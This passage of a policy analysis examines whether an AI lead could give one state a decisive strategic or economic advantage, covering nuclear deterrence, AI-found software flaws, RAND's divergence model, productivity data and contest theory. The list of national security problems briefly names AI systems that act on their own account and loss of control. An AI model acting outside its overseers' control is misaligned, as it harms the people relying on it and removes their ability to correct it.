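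An intelligence explosion could produce such an advantage, and Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that it might change their conclusion. They say the danger depends on whether AI progress creates new threats faster than states can adapt. In the 1960s to 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines fairly well because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to respond, but the United States still never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

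On this evidence, a lead of six months or a year probably would not be enough to disarm China, Russia or the United States if AI kept improving at its recent pace. A lead of several years during an intelligence explosion might be, especially against a government that ignored the danger. The rival would still have a good chance of keeping a few weapons, and the leader would have to act without knowing whether any remained. Even LawAI's Goldstein and Salib, who take the possibility seriously, think that breaking deterrence would endanger everyone, including the winner, because threatened states would take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate.

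Keeping a deterrent would also be expensive and dangerous for the laggard. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. With 1,000, the chance of at least one surviving a 99.9 per cent effective attack rises from 46 to 63 per cent. But building more warheads is expensive and may lead the leading state to build more too. Driving missile trucks faster causes more accidents. Letting junior officers launch missiles if an attack cuts them off from the capital makes an unauthorised launch more likely. The expense and risks are part of L, the laggard's loss from coming second, even if it keeps its independence.

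### Cyberattack as the nearest real test

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, gave the US Senate RAND's list of what could go wrong:

- The sudden appearance of decisive "wonder weapons".
- A broader shift in the balance of power.
- AI that helps non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction.
- AI systems that act on their own account.
- Instability caused by the race itself.

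Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is an AI so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it could carry out a "splendid first cyber strike". This would stop the victim from retaliating with cyberattacks, but it would not necessarily disable its nuclear missiles. Fearon considers the first two dangers on the list too unlikely to justify an intense arms race. He is more worried that AI will give terrorists and other small groups the means of mass killing.

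*The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) points out that AI has no military effect until someone connects it to hardware or infrastructure. Cyberattacks use machines the victim has already built, so they offer the best available evidence of how quickly a leading state could benefit from better AI.

Anthropic's staged release of Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of how long an advantage in skill can last. About five months after Anthropic's staff first had the model, China's Kimi K3 still could not take full control of its target in any of the government testers' Chrome attacks. The best American models did so about half the time. The Chinese government might have had a better model in secret.

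Defenders can reduce the value of that skill by repairing the flaws first. Anthropic's partners had about two months to do so before the public got a similar model, and Firefox's developers used the time well. But many others could not keep up. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that attackers still exploited only about 1.4 per cent of the flaws, but because the total had doubled, defenders had about twice as many attacks to prepare for.

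VulnCheck also examined Anthropic's public list of flaws that its AI had found. It counted 217 that developers had fixed, about 4 per cent of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to them (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). An attacker who had found the same flaws could have used many of them for months.

Repairs can also be fast when the danger is obvious. On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found using AI. News of the flaws had leaked early. Five days later, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no widespread attacks.

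The events of 2026 may understate what a hostile leader could do, because Anthropic told developers about the flaws it found. A government planning an attack would keep such flaws secret until it needed them. But browsers and websites are much easier to reach than nuclear command systems, parts of which are "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to outside networks. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025) argues that even very advanced AI would have no reliable way to reach air-gapped systems. It also notes that Russia has not managed to disable Ukrainian society with cyberattacks, despite having strong reasons to try.

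Even an air-gapped system can be attacked. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a USB stick. But Stuxnet only had to slow down a nuclear programme, and it could fail several times without starting a war. An attack on a rival's nuclear command would have to work everywhere at once. The attacker could not test it on the real system without risking discovery, and the rival might mistake a failed test for the start of a nuclear attack.

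A cyberattack is therefore more likely to support another kind of attack than to defeat a nuclear power by itself. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to take full control of a rival's warning systems, but could confuse them or make their operators doubt what they saw. A ten-minute delay could greatly help an attacker whose missiles were already in the air, but it would help little if the attacker had lost track of a submarine that could still retaliate.

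### States without nuclear weapons

Most countries cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons, so they could lose far more than nuclear-armed states by falling behind. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Weisiger expects AI to widen the gap between armies that use it well and those that do not. A state that leads in AI might use very fast drone swarms to destroy local defences that would stop a human-led force.

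These states could still resist. Weisiger and Fearon think better AI may favour the defender, because an attacker has to cross open ground in view of sensors and drones. Ukraine has used drones to hold off a larger army. The leading state would also have to replace the drones it lost and, if it won, govern the defeated country, which the United States struggled to do in Afghanistan and Iraq. Aschenbrenner's robot police might make occupation easier, but the leading state would have to build them too.

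Many non-nuclear states rely on an ally's nuclear weapons. The Wire China reports that President Emmanuel Macron has offered to extend a French "nuclear umbrella" over Europe and to expand the French arsenal. An ally's promise protects a state less well than its own weapons would, because the ally would have to risk its cities for someone else's. In Fearon's auction, the ally may bid less than it would for its own survival. The protection also disappears if the ally is the state applying the pressure. American nuclear weapons may deter Russia from attacking Canada, but they don't protect Canada from American demands.

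An ally can also lose a conventional war before anyone has to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Fearon gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan in which better AI helps China find and destroy American forces in the western Pacific. The United States could fall behind in AI, lose that battle and still be safe from invasion, but Taiwan, which has neither nuclear weapons nor a formal defence treaty with the United States, could lose its independence.

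## Whether an economic lead grows or fades

Nuclear weapons can keep an invading army out, but they cannot stop a rival's economy from growing. If the leader in AI kept getting richer relative to everyone else, it could eventually outspend the laggard on almost everything. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, published Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* in 2025. Davidson asked whether one country could come to produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output without attacking anybody.

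### How one country could outgrow the rest

Ordinary growth doesn't change countries' relative sizes. If two economies both grow by 3 per cent a year, the one that starts twice as large stays twice as large. Davidson thinks AGI could change this by letting a country use its output to make more workers. A rich country today can buy more machines, but to get more workers it has to wait for children to grow up. If AI and robots did all the work, the country could use their output to build more of them, which would produce more still. Growth would speed up as the economy expanded.

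Davidson illustrates this with a formula in which an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is the number of years and *k* sets the pace of growth. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 100 and initially grows by 4 per cent a year, while the laggard starts with 50 and initially grows by 2 per cent. The leader is 2.7 times as large as the laggard after ten years, six times after 20 and 26 times after 24, even though the laggard has almost doubled its output by then. The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 25, so growth would have to level off before that, and the final gap depends on when it does. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

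Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading with everyone else, the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. So the leader needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks an AI lead might raise the United States above that level. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent.

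A group of countries could do the same, and the United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output. A middle power in that group would rise with it, but might later be outgrown itself. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could prevent this.

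No country makes everything it needs. If the United States cut itself off from trade, it would have to work out how to build ASML's chip-making machines. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade reducing output everywhere to a third of its previous level, but thinks a leader would more plausibly withdraw gradually. If the leader's economy were doubling every year, it could recover quickly from even a large loss.

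Davidson considers the spread of technology a much more serious objection. The leader has to invent each new product, while laggards can buy one and take it apart. The leader's own companies would also help the laggards, because AI that can't do physical work is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are abroad. In his example, American AI systems tell German workers how to build better robots with the machines they already have. Those robots then build the next generation in Germany. If several American companies compete to sell the advice, German manufacturers may keep most of the profit.

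Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. To do this, the American government would have to forbid sales that make Americans richer. Davidson thinks the most likely version is an American-led group that extends today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

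In a LessWrong discussion of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader replied that leaks would become rare once AI did the research, because no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could join a company made up entirely of AIs. The reader thought that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This is a good answer for secrets about how to build AI, but it is less convincing for robots, because buyers can learn from a robot by dismantling it.

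Even a huge lead might be temporary, because others could catch up once the leader reached the limits of what technology can do. Davidson suggests that the leader could stay ahead by claiming resources in space before then. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that held most of the solar system's energy would stay richer even if everyone had the same technology.

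### RAND's model of a widening gap

Davidson describes how feedback widens the gap and copying narrows it, but he does not work out how strong the feedback must be to outweigh the copying. Sytsma's RAND report, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), uses a mathematical model to answer that question. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the laggard has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. This depends more on whether the gap is growing than on its size, so a country only 10 per cent richer than its rival might have such an advantage, while one that is twice as rich but losing ground does not.

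The model has two blocs, each of which makes a single product using capital and labour, with the labour supplied by people or AI. Sytsma tracks the leader's advantage in technology (how productive its AI is), deployment (how much of the economy's work AI does, which is close to adoption), hardware (the chips, data centres and energy that run the AI) and capital (all other buildings and machinery). He measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the blocs, so 0 means they are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

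| Gap | Change per year | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, *x* | λx·*x* + β·*z* | The gap grows or shrinks by itself at the rate λx. Using AI widely also teaches the leader how to improve it. |
| Deployment, *z* | ρ·*x* + λz·*z* − τ·(*z* − *h*) | Better AI gets more use, while the laggard catches up at the rate λz. The last term applies only if the leader lacks the hardware to run all the AI it wants. |
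| Hardware, *h* | μ·*y* + λh·*h* | A richer bloc buys more hardware, while the laggard builds its own. |
| Capital, *k* | δ·(*y* − *k*) | Investment gradually brings the capital gap into line with the income gap. |

The gap in income per head is *y* = 0.3*k* + 0.7(*x* + *z*), where 0.3 is the usual share of income that goes to the owners of capital. If hardware is scarce, *h* replaces *z* in this equation and in the one for technology, because AI that a bloc cannot run adds nothing to its output or technology.

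Suppose better technology and wider deployment together make the leader's labour twice as productive. The leader's income is 62 per cent higher at first, and 100 per cent higher once it has built the extra factories and machines that more productive labour can use. Sytsma also ran a version in which capital adjusts immediately, so income rises by the full 100 per cent at once.

At the start of each simulation, the leader has an outside advantage in technology, deployment and hardware for three months to two years. That advantage then fades, and the feedback determines whether the gaps grow or shrink.

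The most important number is λx. If it is negative, copying closes the technology gap faster than AI widens it. At −0.14, for example, the gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. If λx is positive, the leader's better AI improves itself faster than the laggard can copy it, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion.

### Growth without an intelligence explosion

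Sytsma found two ways for the gap to widen even when λx is negative. He calls one the deployment flywheel. Companies that use AI widely learn what goes wrong, their experience improves the AI, and the better AI gets more use. If there is plenty of hardware, the gap widens when

β·ρ > λx·λz.

The left side measures how strong the loop is, and the right side how strongly the laggard catches up. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink by about 20 per cent a year without the loop. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the lead still fades, but by only about 10 per cent a year. If both are 0.3, the gaps grow by about 10 per cent a year, even though the laggard copies just as fast.

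The hardware-reinvestment loop works through money. AI raises the leader's income, the leader buys more chips, the chips let it run more AI, and the experience improves the technology and raises income again. If hardware is scarce and capital adjusts quickly, this loop widens the gap when

β·μ > λx·(λh + μ).

If the leader is richer and can buy its way out of a chip shortage faster, the shortage will end up holding back only the laggard instead of helping it catch up.

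The loop's plausibility depends partly on μ, the strength of the link between income and hardware. Sytsma considers values from 0.003 to 0.1, which he matches to annual spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3 to 10 per cent of GDP. The upper end would be spending on the scale of a wartime mobilisation. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5 per cent of GDP, roughly half of it above the pre-boom trend. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a forecast that spending on the buildout will average 3.63 per cent of American GDP a year from 2025 to 2032.

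If catching up shrank the technology and hardware gaps by 20 per cent a year, spending 2.5 per cent of GDP would sustain the loop only if β exceeded 1.4, which is above the highest value Sytsma allows (1). At 3.63 per cent of GDP, β would have to exceed 0.9. If catching up were half as fast, β would need to be only about 0.3 or 0.18 respectively. So spending at the level of 2026 could sustain the loop if rivals copied slowly or AI improved a great deal through use. Nobody has measured β for AI that can replace workers, so Sytsma lets it range from 0 to 1.

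### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, 500 for each combination of head start and speed of capital adjustment, with values picked at random from wide ranges. The blocs converged in about a fifth of the simulations. The leader's income per head reached a hundred times the laggard's within 20 years in 39 to 62 per cent of them, depending on the combination.

| Leader's head start | Converge, fast capital | Converge, slow capital | 100-fold gap, fast capital | 100-fold gap, slow capital |
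|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start makes the extreme result more common but barely changes how often the lead fades. Slow capital mostly delays the widening. In the remaining runs the gap was growing, but by year 20 the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich as the laggard, which requires about 1.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. A 100-fold gap after 20 years would require about 26 points a year, so if the laggard grew by 2 per cent a year, the leader would have to grow by about 28 per cent.

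Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had a positive λx. The hardware loop produced 80 of the others. The deployment flywheel produced only two, because a leader that deploys AI very widely soon runs short of chips. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to a 100-fold gap as about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

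He then let the laggard fight back once the leader was five times as rich. In one strategy, "full-stack denial", the laggard restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains and slows the leader's research. The strongest version of this strategy prevented the 100-fold gap in 92.8 per cent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 11.5 per cent of cases with one. A milder strategy, which uses technical standards and procurement rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries, prevented the gap in 19.3 per cent of cases without an intelligence explosion and 0.8 per cent of cases with one.

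The 11.5 per cent figure depends heavily on how Sytsma defined denial. His strongest version lowers λx, which can be as high as 0.5, by only 0.06. If λx starts at 0.3, denial leaves it at 0.24, and the leader's AI keeps improving itself. A laggard that could do more damage, for example by sabotaging data centres, would be more likely to succeed. But a state with a fifth of its rival's income may struggle to restrict that rival's supplies at all, unless it makes something the leader can't get elsewhere. Acting early helps somewhat, as strong denial prevented about a quarter of the explosive cases when the laggard began before the gap had grown large.

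### How much the assumptions decide

These results of 39 to 62 per cent depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew his numbers, so they are not real-world probabilities that second place means economic ruin. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Five-eighths of that range is above zero, so he assumed an intelligence explosion in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. In his equations, a positive λx makes the blocs diverge whatever the other numbers are.

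About 78 per cent of the runs with a positive λx, meaning that AI improves itself faster than rivals can copy it, reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 5 to 6 per cent of the roughly 1,500 others. Someone who gave a positive λx a 10 per cent chance would therefore put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13 per cent, instead of about 50. The 13 per cent figure still depends on Sytsma's ranges for the other parameters, several of which he describes as speculative.

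The top of the range for λx is also uncertain. Sytsma calculates it as

0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53,

and rounds it down to 0.5. The 1.4 is the recent pace of progress in AI software, which doubles the effective value of a given amount of computing about every six months. The 3 comes from assuming that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, an increase of three times the original pace. The 0.5 is the share of software progress that matters for the wider economy. The 0.25 is the share of the speed-up that rivals fail to copy, and Sytsma chose it for simplicity.

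If rivals copied all but 5 per cent of the speed-up, the upper limit would fall to 0.105. Only about a quarter of the range would then be positive, and probably less than a quarter of all runs would reach a 100-fold gap. Through this feedback alone, a 10 per cent lead in technology would take about 37 years to become a 100-fold lead at that limit, compared with about eight years at a λx of 0.5.

The calculation could also err the other way. If automated research made progress six times as fast and rivals missed a quarter of the gain, the limit would be almost 0.9. If automated research did not speed up progress at all, as Google DeepMind reported of its own progress in October 2026, this source of divergence would disappear.

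Sytsma may also have set the maximum speed of copying too low. At −0.30, the fastest rate he considers, a technology gap takes more than two years to halve. Gan's estimates of how quickly a laggard learns from leading AI models imply that copying alone would halve a gap in about five months. The two rates measure slightly different things, since a country can copy a model long before its companies know how to use it well. But simulations that included copying at close to Gan's pace would converge far more often.

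Sytsma's equations also put no limit on how large the gap can grow. If λx stayed at 0.5 for all 20 years, a 10 per cent technology lead would become a ratio with more than 900 digits. No economy could get that far ahead, so the equations can at best describe the early years of a divergence. Sytsma notes that if copying became easier as the gap widened, which seems likely, the gap would eventually stop growing, although it might be very large by then.

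Another strong assumption is that AI can do any work a person can, so a shortage of people never limits output. Sytsma also worked out a version in which people and AI are imperfect substitutes. In that version, a lead in deployment usually matters less while human work remains important, because there are too few people to work with the added AI. This does not rule out a decisive advantage, but it could change how quickly one appears.

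The model also leaves out allies, third countries and loss of control over AI. Davidson's argument about trading blocs shows how much allies could matter, because a laggard that traded with half the world could draw on far more than its own economy. Leaving out loss of control matters most in the simulations where AI improves fastest.

### From an income gap to a loss

The model cannot give a value for L, the loser's fall, because it tracks only the ratio between the blocs. A 100-fold gap could open while the laggard's own income rose. Sytsma points out that if the leader exported products made with AI, both sides might benefit.

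The gap is also measured in income per head, but a state's power depends more on its total income. China has about four times as many people as the United States. If Americans were five times as rich as the Chinese, the American economy would be only about 25 per cent larger than China's, whereas if the Chinese were five times as rich as Americans, China's economy would be about 20 times the size of America's. The possibility of falling five-fold behind is therefore much more serious for the United States than for China, and more serious still for a small country.

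Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage need not be permanent and does not mean the leader can force others to do what it wants. Still, in his example, a leader 100 times as rich as a laggard with the same population could put 10 per cent of its income into hardware each year, and would then spend as much in one year as the laggard produced in ten. A state that rich could afford thousands of missile interceptors even if each cost far more than the missile it stopped.

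The milder runs, in which the leader ends up about 1.3 times as rich, look like ordinary relative decline. Many countries already live with much larger gaps. According to figures Davidson uses, Americans produce nearly three times as much per head as the Chinese, yet the United States cannot simply dictate to China.

### What AI had done to output by late 2026

If the feedback that Davidson and Sytsma describe has begun, growth in the leading country should eventually speed up. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate that data-centre construction in the AI boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6 per cent including the effect of higher share prices on spending.

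The effect was small because America imports most of the equipment. Furman assumes that 75 per cent of the extra investment went on imports, which do not add to American GDP. The leader's spending on AI is therefore raising incomes in the countries that make the chips and other equipment, an effect that a model with only two blocs leaves out. The boom may also be drawing money from other kinds of capital. Private investment outside data centres and their equipment fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023 and 2024 to 16.1 per cent, and construction spending on factories dropped by 22 per cent in a year.

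A lasting economic advantage would have to come from what AI produces, rather than from the money spent on building it. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". American output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Furman told a Chinese business newspaper in July that growth had averaged the same rate since the end of 2019 (Feng, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, "Has AI really raised productivity?"). He thought AI might have added half a percentage point in total over those years.

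Economists at the Federal Reserve reached similar conclusions. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's effect on overall productivity had been small, and that most of the recent improvement began before generative AI was widely used. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026) traced most of the gains to a few industries. Industries that used more AI tended to grow faster, but this explained little of the national change.

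Individual workers often get faster with AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, suggest why this has not raised overall productivity much. A programmer who writes code 10 per cent faster does not make a company 10 per cent more productive if the code has to wait for someone to review it. Use of AI is also shallow. In a survey of American executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found that most executives reported gains from AI, but the gains they could measure were smaller than the ones they perceived.

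Furman expects the benefits to grow. He told the newspaper Yicai that perhaps 10 per cent of companies had learned to use AI well and were gaining a lot, while most had hardly started and some were losing productivity as they experimented. His best guess is that annual productivity growth will rise from 1.5 per cent to about 2.5, not to the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. If the United States got that extra percentage point and its rival got nothing, the American economy would gain about 22 per cent on the rival's in 20 years, and a 100-fold gap would take about 470 years to develop.

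None of this refutes the model, which is about AI that can do every job. AI in 2026 can't do that. Soto and colleagues also note that earlier general-purpose technologies raised productivity only years after companies had invested in them. An intelligence explosion might also begin inside a few laboratories and barely affect GDP until it was well advanced, so a government that waited for national statistics to change could notice too late.

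The hardware loop should be easier to spot early, because it needs AI to earn enough to pay for the next round of chips. In 2026, investors were mostly paying before that income had arrived. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in July that its revenue had grown strongly but it was spending more cash than it took in. If the income arrives, the leader can keep buying hardware at a pace that poorer rivals can't match. If it doesn't, the spending will probably slow before the loop starts.

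These figures also cover only the United States. Faster American growth would leave China further behind only if Chinese companies gained less from AI, and they can already use models good enough for most business tasks.

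## How the cost of losing affects a laggard's effort

The discouragement effect is the tendency of a weaker contestant to cut its effort because it is unlikely to win. If states behave this way, a leader with a big enough advantage can expect its rivals to ease off or drop out. But people who warn that second place would be ruinous usually expect a state with everything to lose to do almost anything to catch up. Contest theory, which economists use to study rivals who spend resources on a prize only one can win, helps show when each side is right.

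### When effort buys a better chance

In a lottery contest, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, as if each unit of effort were a ticket in a draw. A side with 20 of the 60 tickets has a one in three chance of winning. For a state, effort could mean researchers, chips and electricity. Neither side gets back what it spends.

Suppose that either state would gain 100 by winning (V = 100) and lose nothing by losing (L = 0). A unit of effort costs the leader 1 and the laggard 2, perhaps because the laggard has to use older chips. Each side adds effort until one more unit would cost as much as it is worth. This happens when the leader puts in 22.2 units and the laggard 11.1, which gives the laggard a one-in-three chance of winning. At that point, another unit would raise the laggard's chance by about two percentage points, which is worth about 2 when the prize is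 100 and so only matches the unit's cost.

If the laggard's effort costs *c* times the leader's, the general solution is

leader's effort = *c*(V + L) / (1 + *c*)², laggard's effort = (V + L) / (1 + *c*)².

If both sides paid 1 per unit of effort, each would put in 25 units. Most of the laggard's fall from 25 to 11.1 comes from its own high costs, since it would put in only 12.5 against an equally inefficient rival. The remaining 1.4 units are the discouragement effect, which comes from facing a stronger rival. This effect grows with the gap between the two sides, and the same laggard would put in 4.1 units against a rival that paid 0.2 per unit.

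Now suppose losing leaves each side 100 worse off. The stakes, V + L, double from 100 to 200, so each added percentage point in the chance of winning is worth twice as much, and both sides double their effort.

| | L = 0 | L = 100 for both | L = 100 for the laggard only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's effort | 22.2 | 44.4 | 25 |
| Laggard's effort | 11.1 | 22.2 | 25 |
| Laggard's chance of winning | 33% | 33% | 50% |
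| Leader's average result, compared with today | +44.4 | −11.1 | +25 |
| Laggard's average result, compared with today | +11.1 | −77.8 | −50 |

Fear of losing makes the laggard work harder, but its odds of winning stay the same because the leader is just as afraid and works harder too. Even the leader ends up worse off on average than it is today, because the two states together spend almost 89 points on effort.

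The last column shows what happens if only the laggard fears losing. Having twice as much at stake exactly offsets its higher costs and gives it an even chance of winning. This should worry a leader that keeps telling the world that second place means ruin, because if its rival believes the warning but the leader has little to fear, the leader's chance of winning falls from two in three to one in two.

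These results assume that the laggard can raise its effort as much as it wants, which a state under export controls may not be able to do. Suppose L rises to 100 for both sides but a shortage of chips keeps the laggard at 11.1 units of effort. The leader would raise its effort to about 36 units, and the laggard's chance of winning would fall from 33 to about 24 per cent.

### When the laggard can quit

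So far the laggard has had to compete. To decide whether it would rather quit, it needs to know what competing is worth on average. Call its chance of winning *p*. Compared with certain defeat, that chance is worth *p*(V + L). In a lottery contest the laggard spends *p*(1 − *p*)(V + L) on effort, so after paying for it the laggard ends up on average at

−L + *p*²(V + L).

If the laggard has a one-in-three chance of winning, *p*² is one-ninth, so competing leaves it better off than certain defeat by a ninth of the stakes. That is 11.1 points when L is 0 and 22.2 when L is 100.

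Suppose that staying in the race also has a fixed cost of 15, such as the price of the smallest data centre that can train a competitive model. The laggard decides openly whether to pay it before either side chooses its effort. When L is 0, the laggard quits, because competing would gain it only 11.1 before the fixed cost. When L is 100, that gain rises to 22.2, so the laggard stays in. Its expected payoff is then about −93, compared with −100 if it quits. The laggard switches from quitting to staying when L reaches 35.

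A higher cost of losing makes a laggard try harder only if a state that quits still suffers the whole loss. *Optimal Punishment in Contests with Endogenous Entry* (Thomas and Wang, 2013) studies contests in which the worst performer pays a penalty but anyone who stays out avoids it. In the paper's model, a small penalty makes the weakest contestants drop out and those in the middle try less hard, while only the strongest try harder. With three potential contestants and a penalty a quarter as large as the prize, the paper's formula implies that contestants of below-median ability stay out. If the penalty is as large as the prize, nobody enters.

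A state probably can't escape the cost of losing the AI race by staying out. If the winner can break into foreign networks or dominate foreign markets, it can do so even in countries that never built a frontier model. Quitting could make the loss worse, because the state would give up the laboratories that let it copy the leader. The main exception would be if the leader treated defeated rivals more harshly than bystanders.

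### When the leader offers terms

A leader can also make quitting more attractive by offering to spare the laggard part of the loss. It might promise continued access to its models, for example, or a guarantee of the laggard's borders. The laggard should accept if the terms spare it more than it expects to gain by competing. As a share of L, it has to be spared more than

*p*²(V + L) / L.

The table applies this to a laggard with a one-in-three chance of winning and V = 100. The last column includes the fixed cost of 15, which the laggard saves by settling.

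| L | Points the laggard must be spared | Share of L | Share of L, with the fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13.9 | 56% | Quits without any terms |
| 50 | 16.7 | 33% | 3% |
| 100 | 22.2 | 22% | 7% |
| 400 | 55.6 | 14% | 10% |

Without the fixed cost, the laggard demands more points as the loss L grows, but a smaller share of L. With the fixed cost, the share rises, because a laggard facing a small loss is nearly ready to quit anyway. In both columns, the share approaches 11 per cent for very large losses. So a laggard that expects to lose almost everything would give up a one-in-three chance of winning if the leader spared it about a ninth of the loss.

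The laggard's strength matters more than the size of the loss. With an even chance of winning, it would want to be spared 50 per cent of a loss of 100, or 31 per cent if the loss were 400. With one chance in ten, it would settle for being spared 2 per cent of a loss of 100.

The leader would do much better under such terms than by racing. When L is 100 for both sides, it expects to end up at −11.1 by racing but would gain 100 if the laggard quit. Handing over 22.2 of that would leave it with 77.8, almost 90 points more than it expects from racing. Both sides gain from a deal because they keep what they would have spent on the race.

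The laggard has to believe the leader's promise, however. Suppose the leader offers to spare it 60 points out of 100, but the laggard sees only a one-in-three chance that the leader will keep its word. The offer is then worth 20 points to the laggard, less than the 22.2 it gains by racing, so it rejects terms that would suit both sides if it could trust them. The prospect of a ruinous loss therefore keeps a laggard racing only if the leader offers no credible terms.

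Credible terms may be hardest to find when L is largest. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage could impose almost any loss on its rivals, and could also break any agreement once they had dismantled their laboratories. A leader would have more reason to keep a promise if it still needed its rival's robots or minerals, or feared its rival's nuclear weapons.

### When the greater effort always wins

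In a lottery contest, even a weak laggard has some chance of winning. In an all-pay auction, the side that makes the greater effort always wins, so a small advantage can decide the outcome. Neither side recovers its effort, whether it wins or loses.

Suppose the leader has a head start of 120, so the laggard has to put in more than 120 units to win even if the leader does nothing more. Both sides now pay 1 for each unit. *Head Starts in Contests* (Siegel, 2011) defines a contestant's "reach" as the most it could put in without losing money if it were certain to win. If V + L is 100, the laggard's reach is 100, and it gives up because it would have to spend at least 120 to win something worth 100. If V + L is 150, its reach exceeds the head start and it competes, but only some of the time.

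The laggard competes only some of the time because the leader could beat a predictable effort. If the leader knew that the laggard would put in 130, it would bring its own total to 131 and win. When the stakes are 150, the laggard therefore does nothing four times out of five and otherwise picks an effort at random between 120 and 150. The leader relies on its head start alone four times out of five and otherwise adds up to 30 units.

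| V + L | Chance that the laggard competes | Chance that it wins | Laggard's average effort | Leader's average added effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | 20% | 18% | 27 | 3 |
| 200 | 40% | 32% | 64 | 16 |
| 500 | 76% | 47% | 236 | 144 |

A larger L now improves the laggard's odds, unlike in the lottery contest when both sides had the same L. The head start stays at 120 as the stakes rise, so it becomes less of an obstacle. The laggard also works much harder than the leader. Siegel shows that this is a general feature of all-pay auctions with head starts, in which stronger contestants win more often but spend less.

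The laggard gains nothing from this effort on average. When the stakes are 150, its 18 per cent chance of winning is worth 27 points, exactly the effort it puts in. Its expected payoff is −L whether or not it competes, so it should accept any credible terms, however poor. If it also had to give up a further fixed 15 points openly before the contest began, it would quit no matter how large L was.

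So a large L keeps a laggard in the race more reliably if winning depends partly on luck. AI research involves luck, since a laboratory can't know in advance which ideas will work, and Chinese companies have stayed within months of American ones with far fewer chips. But a contest to build the most computing power would be closer to an all-pay auction, because the richer side could outspend the other.

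### Doubts about the discouragement effect

In *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) concluded that the discouragement effect has no robust theoretical basis in the standard models of contests where each side chooses its effort once. Economists often say that contests between unequal rivals produce less effort because the weaker side, which will probably lose, tries less, and the stronger side can then relax. Only one commonly used model fits this explanation exactly, and in others inequality can raise total effort.

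In the lottery contest above, whether inequality lowers or raises total effort depends on the comparison. With L = 0, the leader and laggard together put in 33.3 units. That is less than the 50 units that two contestants as able as the leader would put in, and less than the 37.5 from two contestants halfway between the two in ability. But it is more than the 25 from two contestants as able as the laggard.

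Drugov and Ryvkin mainly study total effort, while this section concerns the laggard's effort. In several of their examples the laggard cuts its effort, even when the favourite responds by working harder. But they also have a model in which a stronger rival makes both sides work harder, because effort then has more influence on who wins. With a prize of 100, for example, the laggard's effort could double from 5 to 10 while its chance of winning fell from 50 to 40 per cent.

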